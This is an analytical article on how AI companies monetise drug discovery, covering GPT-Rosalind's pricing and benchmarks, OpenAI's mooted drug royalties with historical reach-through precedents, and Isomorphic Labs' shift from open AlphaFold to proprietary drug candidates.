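OpenAI also works on mathematics and on automating AI research, but its product with published prices is for the life sciences. On 16 April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research. The model reviews literature, analyses data, proposes hypotheses and plans experiments, using outside databases and tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists as customers the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the equipment supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute. Novo Nordisk joined them in June.

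OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* recommends the model mainly for early discovery and for people who analyse biological data by computer. Organisations must pass a safety review before they can use it. The API version is for internal research only, so a company that sells chemistry software cannot build GPT-Rosalind into its product. OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, which matters to companies whose main asset is unpublished results.

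Customers paid nothing extra for the model at first because it did not consume credits during the preview, The Decoder reported at the launch. From 5 October 2026 OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. It has since added a stronger version built on GPT-6, and published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for it on 30 October. That version costs $15 and $75, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, the company's general flagship, according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. OpenAI offers the GPT-6 version at a promotional price on one of its enterprise plans until at least the end of December.

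OpenAI charges 50% more for biological expertise than for its best general model. This gives it a modest share in the value of research without a claim on the results. Anthropic's 210-million-token enzyme search would cost at most $15,750 at GPT-6 Rosalind's output price, of which $5,250 is the premium.

OpenAI gives approved laboratories at US universities free access to GPT-Rosalind through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which it announced on 15 October in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. Each group receives up to 30 ChatGPT Business seats for up to 12 months, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. The plan includes no API credits. Many of the doctoral students who learn to use the model there will later work for drug companies, which is probably worth more to OpenAI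 than the seats.

### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI supports these prices with results from tests, several of which it designed itself. In LifeSciBench, outside experts judge the model's work on tasks from six areas, including handling evidence, designing experiments and communicating results. In GeneBench, an agent receives realistic genomic data and must plan an analysis, check the data's quality, correct for problems and reach an answer a scientist could act on. MedChemBench covers the chemistry of turning a molecule into a drug, and LabWorkBench covers how changes to a laboratory protocol affect the outcome. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, which describes the June version, and the last column comes from OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*.

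| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Change in tokens used | Advertised gain per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneBench | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% fewer | 53.7% |
| MedChemBench | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% fewer | 18.0% |
| LabWorkBench | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% fewer | 19.6% |

Most of the advertised 53.7% gain on GeneBench comes from using fewer tokens. GPT-Rosalind scored about 6% higher than the model it was compared with and used 31% fewer tokens, which together give roughly the advertised gain in score per token. This saves money for customers who pay by the token, but GPT-Rosalind still failed almost four in five of the tasks, and its gain of 1.2 percentage points could be chance unless the test is large. The improvement on LabWorkBench is the most convincing, partly because that benchmark's data are private and so cannot have leaked into training.

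Buntz noticed that OpenAI left Anthropic's models out of the LifeSciBench ranking, which compared GPT-Rosalind with OpenAI's own GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A drug company is quite likely to be choosing between GPT-Rosalind and Claude, and the ranking doesn't help with that choice.

GPT-Rosalind was tested at the April launch on unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The best of ten submissions from the model ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores by human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at designing new ones. That is impressive, but a laboratory with ten candidate answers does not know in advance which is best. On LABBench2, a public test of research tasks, the model beat the older GPT-5.4 on only six of eleven tasks.

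OpenAI says it uses LifeSciBench to align its progress with the needs of life sciences research, so customers' everyday work becomes a target for development. This should produce a model that is good at reviewing evidence and repairing protocols. It may do less to improve the model's ability to make discoveries, because none of these tests measures whether a drug target the model proposed held up years later in patients.

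Investors still took the launch seriously. Quartz (2026) reported that shares in Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which designs drugs with AI, and the software company Schrödinger fell more than 5%, while shares in IQVIA and Charles River, which run trials and laboratory studies under contract, fell up to 3.2% and 2.6% respectively.

### Orchestra Bio

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI moved from research into the management of drug development by buying Orchestra Bio, a start-up whose AI agents help drug makers run their programmes. Mills (2026) broke the news on Axios in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*. OpenAI plans to combine Orchestra's staff and software with Rosalind. It did not disclose the price or a release date for the joint tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio to Develop AI Tools for Drug Programs* (2026).

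Orchestra's agents track a programme's studies, suppliers and deadlines and work out how a problem with one affects the others. The Tribune's *OpenAI acquires drug development platform Orchestra Bio, expands life sciences push* gives the example of a failed manufacturing batch that could delay a clinical trial. The agents find the activities and dates that depend on the batch, gather the relevant information and compare possible responses for people to choose from.

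This work is routine, but a drug company can put a price on it. Patents expire on a fixed date, so a medicine that reaches the market a month earlier gains roughly a month of sales. For a product selling $1 billion a year, that is about $83 million. With a 5% chance of approval, the expected gain is about $4 million, before discounting for the wait. Scheduling software doesn't improve the odds that the drug works. Anthropic made a similar purchase when it bought Coefficient Bio, so both companies now want to sell drug makers help with coordinating a programme as well as with its science.

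| Product | Who it is for | What OpenAI earns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind, version 5.5 | Vetted organisations | $5 and $25 per million tokens read and written |
| GPT-6 Rosalind Research | A smaller set of approved organisations | $15 and $75 per million tokens |
| Life sciences plugins for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Any Codex user | Nothing for the plugins themselves |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Approved US university laboratories | Nothing for up to 12 months |
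| Orchestra Bio's software | Drug companies' programme teams | No price announced for the combined product |

### How the royalty proposal unfolded

Months before any of these prices existed, OpenAI had talked about another way to earn money. On 18 January 2026 Friar published a post that was mostly about computing capacity, but towards the end she turned to scientific research, drug discovery, energy and finance. "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created", she wrote, comparing the change to the way the internet had evolved. She did not define the three terms or say which customers she had in mind.

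She was more specific on a podcast that month, where she described OpenAI collecting a portion of the sales of a drug that a customer had found with its technology. The Information reported that she also suggested, on a panel in Davos during the World Economic Forum's meeting, that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered". A share of sales would give OpenAI money, whereas a licence might also give it a right to develop or resell the drug.

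Many people concluded that OpenAI meant to claim part of anything anyone invented with ChatGPT. Weil replied on X that Friar had been referring to large organisations' interest in partnerships based on licences or intellectual property, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. He said OpenAI was not doing this yet, and any future agreement would be a bespoke contract with a company, "not something that would impact individual users". OpenAI's standard terms already assigned the model's output to the user, so the rumour had little basis. But Weil left open the possibility of such agreements with companies.

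Altman offered a third version on 3 February, at a Cisco conference. He expected some AI-driven science to need a lot of money, and suggested that OpenAI might act as "an investor in some of those cases". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* adds that he meant work too expensive for customers to pay for alone, and that he too described it as a possibility for later. This is a better deal for the customer than Friar's, because an investor supplies money or computing that the project lacks and loses it if the project fails, while a licensor of software risks very little.

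The next day, Albergotti (2026) argued against the proposal in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, published on the news site Semafor. He described it as an offer of free software to biotechnology companies in exchange for royalties. He argued that AI can already produce plenty of drug candidates and that the bottleneck is trials. AI-generated candidates, he wrote, do better than others in Phase I safety trials but are no more likely to win approval. He compared the offer to giving Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word for a percentage of his next novel.

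His evidence on trials is thinner than he suggests. A 2024 study by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, well above the usual rate, and about 40% passed Phase II, which they judged to be in line with past averages. Only about ten molecules had completed Phase II. As of April 2026, no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had passed Phase III, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, so nobody can yet know whether such drugs are more likely than other drugs to win approval.

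The bottleneck argument is also weaker than he suggests. If a model does not help, a drug company should refuse to pay a software fee for it too, and should prefer a royalty, which costs nothing when the drug fails. The comparison with Word is stronger, since King could write the same novel in any other word processor. A customer would also owe royalties on drugs that would have succeeded without the model, and it has no way to tell which ones those are.

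The terms OpenAI has made public since then have been conventional. It released GPT-Rosalind ten weeks after Albergotti's article, and neither the launch announcement nor the June update mentions a royalty or a share in a drug. Its contracts with customers such as Novo Nordisk are private and could include either, but nobody has announced such a deal.

### What a royalty would be worth

A simple calculation shows why OpenAI may have found token fees more attractive. The value today of a royalty on one drug programme is

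V = p × r × S × A / (1 + d)^T

where

- p is the chance that the programme ends in an approved drug, here 5%;
- r is the royalty rate, here 1%;
- S is yearly sales after launch, here $1 billion for ten years;
- d is the discount rate, the yearly return that an investor demands for waiting and for risk, here 10%;
- A converts ten equal yearly payments into one sum at launch, and equals (1 − 1.1^−10) / 0.1, or 6.14;
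- T is the number of years until launch, here 12.

All the inputs are illustrative. One per cent of $1 billion a year is $10 million a year, which is worth $61.4 million at launch. A 5% chance of receiving that is worth $3.07 million. Discounting it over twelve years divides it by 3.14, which leaves about $1 million.

If the customer instead signed a software contract for $1 million a year over the same twelve years, the payments would be worth $6.8 million at the same discount rate. The royalty would have to reach about 7% to match that. CSPC, the Chinese company in AstraZeneca's 2025 deal, agreed to single-digit royalties for supplying drug candidates, so OpenAI would be asking for a similar royalty for supplying a tool.

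Doubling the chance of success, p, doubles the value, and each year added to the wait, T, lowers it by about 9%. In the table, the fee always runs until launch.

| Illustration | p | T | Value today of a 1% royalty | Royalty that matches $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on a new target, at industry averages | 2.8% | 16 years | $0.4 million | 21% |
| The example above | 5% | 12 years | $1.0 million | 7% |
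| A drug entering human trials, at industry averages | 7.9% | 10.5 years | $1.8 million | 3.5% |
| The odds and speed that Novartis's chief executive hopes AI will bring | 16% | 8 years | $4.6 million | 1.2% |

The first row fits GPT-Rosalind best, because OpenAI recommends the model for early discovery. The assumed sales of $1 billion a year are also high, since most approved drugs sell much less.

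The calculation understates the value of royalties because it compares a software contract for the whole company with a royalty on a single programme. If the customer starts seven programmes with the model today, 1% royalties on all seven are together worth as much as the fee. There is a 70% chance that none of the seven succeeds and OpenAI receives nothing from that customer, but across a hundred customers the results would average out.

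The size and timing of royalties are harder problems to solve. To collect $1 billion a year from a 1% royalty, OpenAI would need a hundred drugs that each sell $1 billion a year, and the US Food and Drug Administration approves only around fifty new drugs a year. Friar stresses in her post that OpenAI must commit to computing capacity years in advance, so its bills come due long before it would receive royalties.

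A 1% royalty can look cheap to the customer. If a better model raised the chance of success from 5% to 5.5%, the extra expected sales would be worth about $9.8 million today. At a 25% profit margin, that is about $2.4 million in profit, against a royalty costing $1.1 million. A drug company that believed in the improvement should sign, but it would have to take the half-point on trust, because measuring it would require hundreds of drug programmes and a decade or more.

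### The precedent of reach-through royalties

Biologists had this dispute over research tools in the 1990s. A reach-through royalty is a payment on sales of a product that was discovered with a tool but does not contain it. The best-known case involved Cre-lox, a method that uses an enzyme to cut a chosen gene out of a mouse's DNA, often in only one tissue. DuPont, which held the patent, wanted universities to accept limits on sharing mice and give it a claim on later discoveries. Scientists objected, and in 1998 DuPont agreed with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to let academic researchers use the method free for non-commercial work.

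Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg, two law professors, examined such terms that year in *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* They saw that both parties might like them, because a researcher with little money can start at once and pay only if the work succeeds, while the tool's owner may earn more than any laboratory could pay in advance. But they worried that the claims would accumulate. A drug project uses many tools, and if ten owners each hold a claim to 1% of sales, the project owes 10% of any future sales before anyone has tested the drug in a patient. The researchers also have to find and negotiate with each owner. Heller and Eisenberg called this a tragedy of the anticommons, in which so many people can block or charge for a resource that too few use it. In 1999 the NIH issued guidelines urging the institutions it funds to share their research tools without claiming rights to what others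 discover with them.

The courts then limited what a tool's owner can demand without a contract. Housey Pharmaceuticals held patents on a method of screening for compounds that affect a chosen protein, and it wanted royalties on drugs that Bayer found that way. A trial court in Delaware rejected Bayer's argument that asking for royalties on drug sales was a misuse of the patents, since Bayer had not shown that Housey forced those terms on it. But in 2003 a federal appeals court held that US law on imported products of a patented process covers physical goods that the process makes, but not information, or a drug that the process only helped to identify. A tool's owner can therefore collect a reach-through royalty if the customer agrees to one, but has little legal recourse if the customer refuses.

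OpenAI has one advantage over DuPont. Laboratories can share mice unnoticed, but GPT-Rosalind runs on computers OpenAI controls, and everyone who uses it has accepted a contract. OpenAI could also see who had used the model, though the dispute over credit would remain.

OpenAI's position is weaker than DuPont's on the point that matters most, because its customers have alternatives. Cre-lox had few good substitutes, and DuPont still gave way to academic scientists. When GPT-Rosalind appeared, pharmaphorum's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind, its drug discovery AI* noted that Nvidia, Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs and Anthropic already offered rival systems and that Amazon had launched one days earlier. Novo Nordisk and the Allen Institute already use both GPT-Rosalind and Claude. Such customers will accept a royalty only up to the extra value they get from GPT-Rosalind over Claude, and neither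 OpenAI nor Anthropic has measured that difference.

Royalty stacking would also get worse. GPT-Rosalind does much of its work by using other people's databases and design programs. If OpenAI may claim a share of a drug because its model helped, the owners of those tools can make the same claim.

### Whether the offer suits small biotechnology companies

The best defence of the proposal is the advantage that Heller and Eisenberg conceded. A biotechnology start-up with no revenue may be glad to pay in royalties because it lacks cash. Large drug makers can pay the fee, so smaller companies might accept the proposal even if large ones refused it.

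If a start-up gets only free model access in return for a royalty, it probably saves too little to justify the deal. Ten searches the size of Anthropic's enzyme hunt would cost it at most $157,500 at GPT-6 Rosalind's prices. The start-up runs short of money later, when a single Phase II trial can cost tens of millions of dollars. Free model access does not fund that trial, and the investors who do will object to an existing royalty on sales.

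The offer would also appeal most to start-ups with doubts about their drugs, since they would be promising a percentage of sales that may never happen. A start-up that is confident in its drug would rather pay a small fee and keep all the sales. OpenAI would end up with claims on the weaker projects unless it examined each one, as a venture capital firm does.

Altman's version answers these objections better, because an investor provides the money a start-up lacks and chooses where to put it. But it would take OpenAI into a different business, one that fits badly with how its finance chief, Friar, describes the company. In the post that began the episode, Friar wrote that OpenAI manages its spending on computing by "keeping the balance sheet light, partnering rather than owning". Funding drug trials for a share of the proceeds would tie up cash for a decade or more.

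## How Alphabet moved from AlphaFold to owning drug candidates

OpenAI has mostly sold tools for other companies' research, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, has set out to own medicines. It is doing this through Isomorphic Labs, a London company that Demis Hassabis founded within the group in 2021. Isomorphic grew out of AlphaFold, a model that Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind had given away.

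### A free model and the company that followed

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Most drugs work by fitting into part of a protein's shape, and measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. The model first collects related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines many such hints to predict where the atoms are. DeepMind trained the network on roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over five decades and placed in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

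DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2020 at CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. On a typical target, AlphaFold 2 placed the protein's backbone to within about the width of an atom. John Jumper and colleagues described the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), and DeepMind released the code at the same time. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute also opened a free database, which grew to more than 200 million predicted structures. The licence on the model's weights (the numbers a network learns in training) at first ruled out commercial use, but DeepMind dropped that condition in early 2022, so any drug company could run AlphaFold 2 without paying DeepMind.

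Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for this work. Alphabet probably gave up little money by releasing it, because a chemist cannot tell from a protein's shape which molecule will bind to it, or how tightly. Isomorphic's job was to build on AlphaFold. Alphabet formed the company to commercialise AlphaFold, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026).

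### How the terms changed with AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 Google DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, the class that includes most pills. It starts from a random cloud of atoms and shifts them step by step until they form a plausible structure, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. In a test on 428 proteins with small molecules attached, AlphaFold 3 put the molecule within two ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of its true position about 76% of the time. Vina, a standard program that, unlike AlphaFold 3, was given the protein's measured shape, did so about 52% of the time.

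A drug company would pay for such predictions, and DeepMind published the paper without the code. Outsiders instead got a website that allowed ten predictions a day, barred commercial work and accepted only a short list of common small molecules. Chemists could not use it to get predictions for a new compound, the case drug designers care about most.

Stephanie Wankowicz, a structural biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, and nine colleagues argued in an open letter to *Nature* that nobody could check or build on the paper's claims without a working copy of the model. More than 1,000 scientists later signed the letter. Roland Dunbrack, one of the nine colleagues, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had asked for the code but not received it. *Nature*'s editors answered that private companies fund most of the world's research and might publish less if journals insisted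 on code. They also mentioned the risk of biological misuse.

DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so on 11 November 2024, but only for non-commercial use, while commercial use stayed with Isomorphic. Academics must ask Google for the weights, Google decides who gets them, and nobody may use the predictions to train a competing model.

By then others had begun to rebuild the model from the published description. In September 2024 the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which scored 77% on the same test of small molecules. Drug companies could use it free through a website. Six days after AlphaFold 3's code appeared, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 with its weights and training code, under a licence that allows any use. ByteDance and Baidu also built their own versions. Isomorphic's exclusive position in this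 kind of prediction had lasted about half a year.

Others reproduced AlphaFold 3 quickly because the paper explained the method in detail and most of the training data were public. The reproductions also weaken the safety argument for restricting AlphaFold 3. Anyone could use Boltz-1, so the restrictions limited academics who wanted DeepMind's version more than they limited anyone intent on harm. Boltz has since become a company, and Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that it raised $110 million in November 2026 and has partnerships with six of the world's 20 largest drug makers. A drug company can now build on Boltz's models without paying Alphabet.

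### Partners' programmes and Isomorphic's own

Isomorphic has two kinds of drug programme. In the first, a partner drug company chooses the biological target, Isomorphic designs molecules by computer, and the partner tests them and sells any that succeed. Isomorphic receives the usual upfront, milestone and royalty payments. In the second, Isomorphic chooses the target and owns the candidate. Fortune (2025) reported that Isomorphic aims to license these candidates to larger companies after early trials in people, so that those companies would pay for the expensive late trials.

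| Partner | Announced | Scope | Upfront | Milestones, at most | Royalties on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | Small molecules for several targets | $45 million | $1.7 billion | Up to low double-digit percentages |
| Novartis | January 2024 | Small molecules for three targets, with up to three programmes added in February 2025 | $37.5 million, plus some research costs | $1.2 billion | Mid-single to low double-digit percentages |
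| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | Several targets and several types of drug | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Merck & Co. (MSD outside North America) | November 2026 | Small molecules for one cancer target | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Tiered, at rates not disclosed |

Isomorphic Labs' deals with Lilly and Novartis brought in $82.5 million at signing, with up to $2.9 billion to follow. The Lilly figures come from the announcement by Isomorphic Labs (2024), and the Novartis figures from Goodwin's *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024), a notice by the law firm that advised Isomorphic. If every milestone payment required an approved drug, and each project had the industry's 2.8% chance of reaching approval from the start of discovery, the later payments would be worth about $81 million on average, before discounting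 for the delay. That is probably too low because some milestones fall due earlier, but the two contracts are still likely worth far closer to $200 million than to $3 billion.

Hassabis called Isomorphic Labs' two partnerships "lighthouse partnerships", according to Endpoints News, which reports that both aim at targets that are hard to drug. Novartis has since added programmes to its original three. Isomorphic Labs' *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations* quotes Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, on new areas of chemistry that traditional methods could not have explored. Novartis runs its own experiments on the designs, so its decision to add programmes is better evidence of their usefulness than a benchmark result. However, it has not said what the added programmes cost or whether any molecule from the first three is heading for trials.

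Investors have put $7.7 billion into Isomorphic, about 93 times what Lilly and Novartis paid at signing. Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, its first outside money, and $2.1 billion in May 2026. On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion in a round led by Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, with Alphabet investing again. BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C* ranks that round as the industry's largest private fundraising so far.

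Isomorphic has declined to comment on its value. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* gives a reported figure of $50 billion, which is more than Biogen is worth, and Biogen sells billions of dollars of medicines a year. A rough calculation shows how many drug candidates would justify that value. If a wholly owned drug sells $1 billion a year for ten years and 60% of that is left after the costs of making and selling it, the drug is worth $3.7 billion at launch, using a 10% discount rate. In the same article, Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, hopes for a launch after eight years and a 12% chance of approval for a drug that enters human trials (elsewhere he has said 16%). On those figures, the drug is worth about $206 million today, and Isomorphic would need about 240 such drugs to be worth $50 billion, before counting the cost of trials.

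A few very large successes would also be enough. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda has sold nearly $30 billion in a year, about thirty times as much as the drug in the example. Investors may also expect Isomorphic's odds to be much better than 12%, which would change the calculation a lot, but nobody outside the company has seen evidence of better odds yet.

Other explanations for the price have less to do with the drugs. In GEN's *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery*, a trade-press report on the May round, the analyst Andrii Buvailo suggests that either Alphabet and the venture firm Thrive Capital believe in the company and are buying before clinical results reset its price, or valuations in the field no longer have anything to do with clinical proof. The reputation of the founder, Demis Hassabis, must also affect the price. CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI a z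 Evropy chtějí změnit* reports that he stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become Alphabet's chief scientist, partly to give more time to Isomorphic, which he still runs.

### What IsoDDE can do and who has tested it

The money will pay to expand Isomorphic's drug design engine, IsoDDE, a set of models that the company keeps private. IsoDDE estimates how tightly a compound will bind as well as where it fits, which helps chemists better choose which compounds to make, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). It also predicts how a protein changes shape around a drug and looks for cryptic pockets, which are binding sites that stay closed until the right molecule opens them.

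Such pockets can be very valuable. Biologists knew from the 1980s that mutations in the protein KRAS drive many cancers, but its surface seemed to have nowhere for a drug to bind. In 2013 chemists found a hidden pocket in one mutant form, and in 2021 regulators approved the first drug that binds to it. If IsoDDE can routinely find pockets like that, it could help researchers develop drugs for other proteins that biologists are already confident play a role in disease.

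In February 2026 Isomorphic published test results for IsoDDE, but not its method. The company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a set of proteins and molecules unlike those in the training data, and that it estimated binding strength better than slow physics simulations do. IsoDDE also located a hidden site on cereblon, the protein that thalidomide acts on. Dubach, a blogger who follows the field, points out that experimentalists had needed 15 years to find this site. Because they had already found it, IsoDDE's result was a check against a known answer.

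The terms have tightened with each model.

| Model | What the developer published | Who can run it | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Method, code and weights | Anyone | Open to all since early 2022 |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Method at once, code after six months | Academics on request, others through a website | Kept for Isomorphic |
| IsoDDE (2026) | Test results | Isomorphic | Isomorphic and its partners |

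No independent group has published a test of IsoDDE, and none can do so without the company's help. Partners do test the molecules Isomorphic designs. Under the January 2026 agreement, for instance, Johnson & Johnson does the laboratory work. But partners publish little about compounds they hope to patent, and Isomorphic has no reason to repeat the openness that let Boltz and Chai catch up.

The company's own account has meanwhile grown bolder. 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026), an enthusiastic article on a Chinese technology site, retells an essay by Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg. By this account, IsoDDE searches a space of 10^60 possible molecules in days, while conventional screening tests at most a billion. The comparison is misleading because IsoDDE can't be checking every molecule in that space, which would take more than 10^43 years at a billion molecules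 a second. It must instead propose candidates, keep the promising ones and vary them, as a good chemist does. That may well work better than screening a fixed library, but the size of the space is no evidence that it does. The essay's main example is an unnamed "Target D", so outsiders can't repeat it.

Isomorphic has also delayed its first human trials. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. In July Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, told Fortune that the company was very close to testing its drugs in people. In January 2026 Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported in May that he told Bloomberg he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work, which is hard to reconcile with Murdoch's statement. The November announcement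 mentions positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology but gives no date for human trials. Isomorphic has still not named a drug candidate.

One-year delays are common in drug development, but this one means the company still has no results in patients after five years. Only such results could settle what IsoDDE is worth.

### Co-Scientist, the general assistant

Google's other approach to discovery resembles those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and Google offers it to researchers through its own products. A scientist describes a problem in ordinary language. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The system then runs a tournament that compares the hypotheses in pairs and gives each a chess-style rating. Other agents combine and refine the highest-rated hypotheses, and the cycle repeats.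 The developers released a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published the study in May 2026. A third Google system, AlphaEvolve, looks for better algorithms, many for Google's own use.

One of the study's experiments concerned how bacteria share genes, including genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London studies cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that travel between bacteria in a virus-like shell. A virus that infects bacteria also needs a tail to attach to its host, and a given tail usually fits only a narrow range of bacteria. The cf-PICIs make a shell but no tail, yet the same ones appear in very different species, and the group wanted to know how they got there.

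The researchers had already found the answer but had not published it. The shells attach to tails from different viruses, so they can enter whatever bacteria those tails fit. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a page of background, the question and a couple of relevant papers. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses, with the correct one at the top.

This was a clever design because the answer had not been published, though the model could have read most of the parts. *New Scientist* pointed out in 2025 that a paper by the same group two years earlier had described the shells taking tails from viruses, and Penadés agreed that the pieces were all in print. Co-Scientist made the useful inference from one virus's tails to those of many. The group had spent its years of work largely on proving that inference, so it is unfair to compare those years with Co-Scientist's two days. The scientists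 had also picked a question they knew had a neat answer.

The study's other experiments tested questions whose answers were not already known. For example, some existing drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Many compounds do that without ever helping a patient, so the result justifies little beyond further experiments.

Here Google, like Anthropic with Claude Science, can charge for access and computing, but the laboratory keeps the idea. Alphabet created Isomorphic because it wanted more than such fees from its protein models.

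### The record in patients

The number of AI-enabled drug candidates in clinical trials is not yet rising fast, which suggests that AI has not yet transformed drug discovery. In March 2026 researchers identified 129 such candidates from 69 companies, up from about 117 eight months earlier, according to a Reuters report on the news site Ya Libnan. Most are at an early stage. Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow at the University of Chicago who worked on the count, expects a sharp rise within three years but doesn't know whether these drugs will succeed more often than others.

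Few drugs developed with AI have shown good results in patients. The clearest result is for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine's software chose the drug's biological target and designed the molecule. The company's Phase IIa trial in China enrolled 71 patients for 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging because the disease normally only gets worse, but the groups were tiny, the ranges of uncertainty overlapped, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. By contrast, an eczema cream from the British company BenevolentAI did no better than placebo in a Phase IIa trial in 2023, and the American company Recursion dropped its leading drug for a brain blood-vessel disease in 2025.

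The drug candidate furthest along is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that has passed Phase III trials and awaits a decision from the US regulator. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with software from Schrödinger that combines physics simulation and machine learning. Whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, told the Hindustan Times that nobody noticed because "we weren't calling it AI".

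Drug companies say they are already faster in the early stages. Novo Nordisk told Reuters it now needs three rounds of designing, making and testing molecules instead of about eight, and that each takes four weeks instead of eight. If the rounds run one after another, that is 12 weeks instead of about 64. At Novartis, getting from the start of a project to a drug candidate now takes between 18 months and two years, down from three years, according to Marshall. These are the companies' own figures, and they cover a small part of the dozen years or more that a drug takes. Sanofi's example is more interesting because it involves the trials themselves. The company says AI helped it skip a dose-selection study for its asthma drug lunsekimig, which saved at least a year.

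Isomorphic says its mission is to cure all disease, but it has not yet cured any. Aliza Apple runs TuneLab, Eli Lilly's service that lets smaller companies use some of Lilly's AI models. She told Reuters that it would be "great for them to cure one" before anyone talked about the rest. Lilly is both Isomorphic's partner and a rival supplier of AI models, so she has reasons to praise the technology and to play down Isomorphic's version of it.

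In the Hindustan Times column, Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, says AI is getting better at designing molecules, but most drugs that fail in trials fit their target well and the target turns out to be the wrong one. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 programmes against each of the eight most popular targets and expects AI to make the crowding worse. Isomorphic's answer is to work on targets that are widely accepted but that nobody has managed to drug, as with KRAS. That makes sense for a company whose AI is good at designing molecules, but it leaves Isomorphic dependent on a fairly short list of such targets unless its newer models of disease biology can add to it.

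### Who will keep the value

Zasocitinib also shows how the proceeds from a drug can be divided. In 2022, Takeda agreed to pay Nimbus $4 billion upfront for the drug and up to $2 billion more if sales go well. Schrödinger, which had supplied the software and held shares in Nimbus, received about $147 million of the upfront payment. Nearly all the rest went to the candidate's other owners. Schrödinger would have earned even less from software fees, so Alphabet has a strong case for owning candidates, provided they reach the stage where a company like Takeda will pay billions.

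Before that stage, drug companies have an advantage because they hold private experimental data, and no public archive of such data exists like the one that trained AlphaFold. Novo Nordisk and Sanofi told Reuters that they do not give frontier laboratories their private data to train models. Matt Truppo, who leads Sanofi's AI strategy in research, says that without data to train on "it breaks down very quickly". He too expects it to take time before AI works as well outside the areas where Sanofi has the most data. Drug companies are also hiring outside developers to build models for them. GEN reports that Pfizer has licensed Chai's antibody-design model, along with a custom version trained on Pfizer's data.

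The Merck deal suggests how Isomorphic plans to handle this. According to Isomorphic Labs (2026), Merck will supply selected private data sets, and Isomorphic will run IsoDDE with them. The data are for this project only, so Isomorphic may not be able to keep what its models learn from them. Isomorphic also has an option to pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties. Neither the Lilly nor the Novartis announcement of 2024 mentions such an option.

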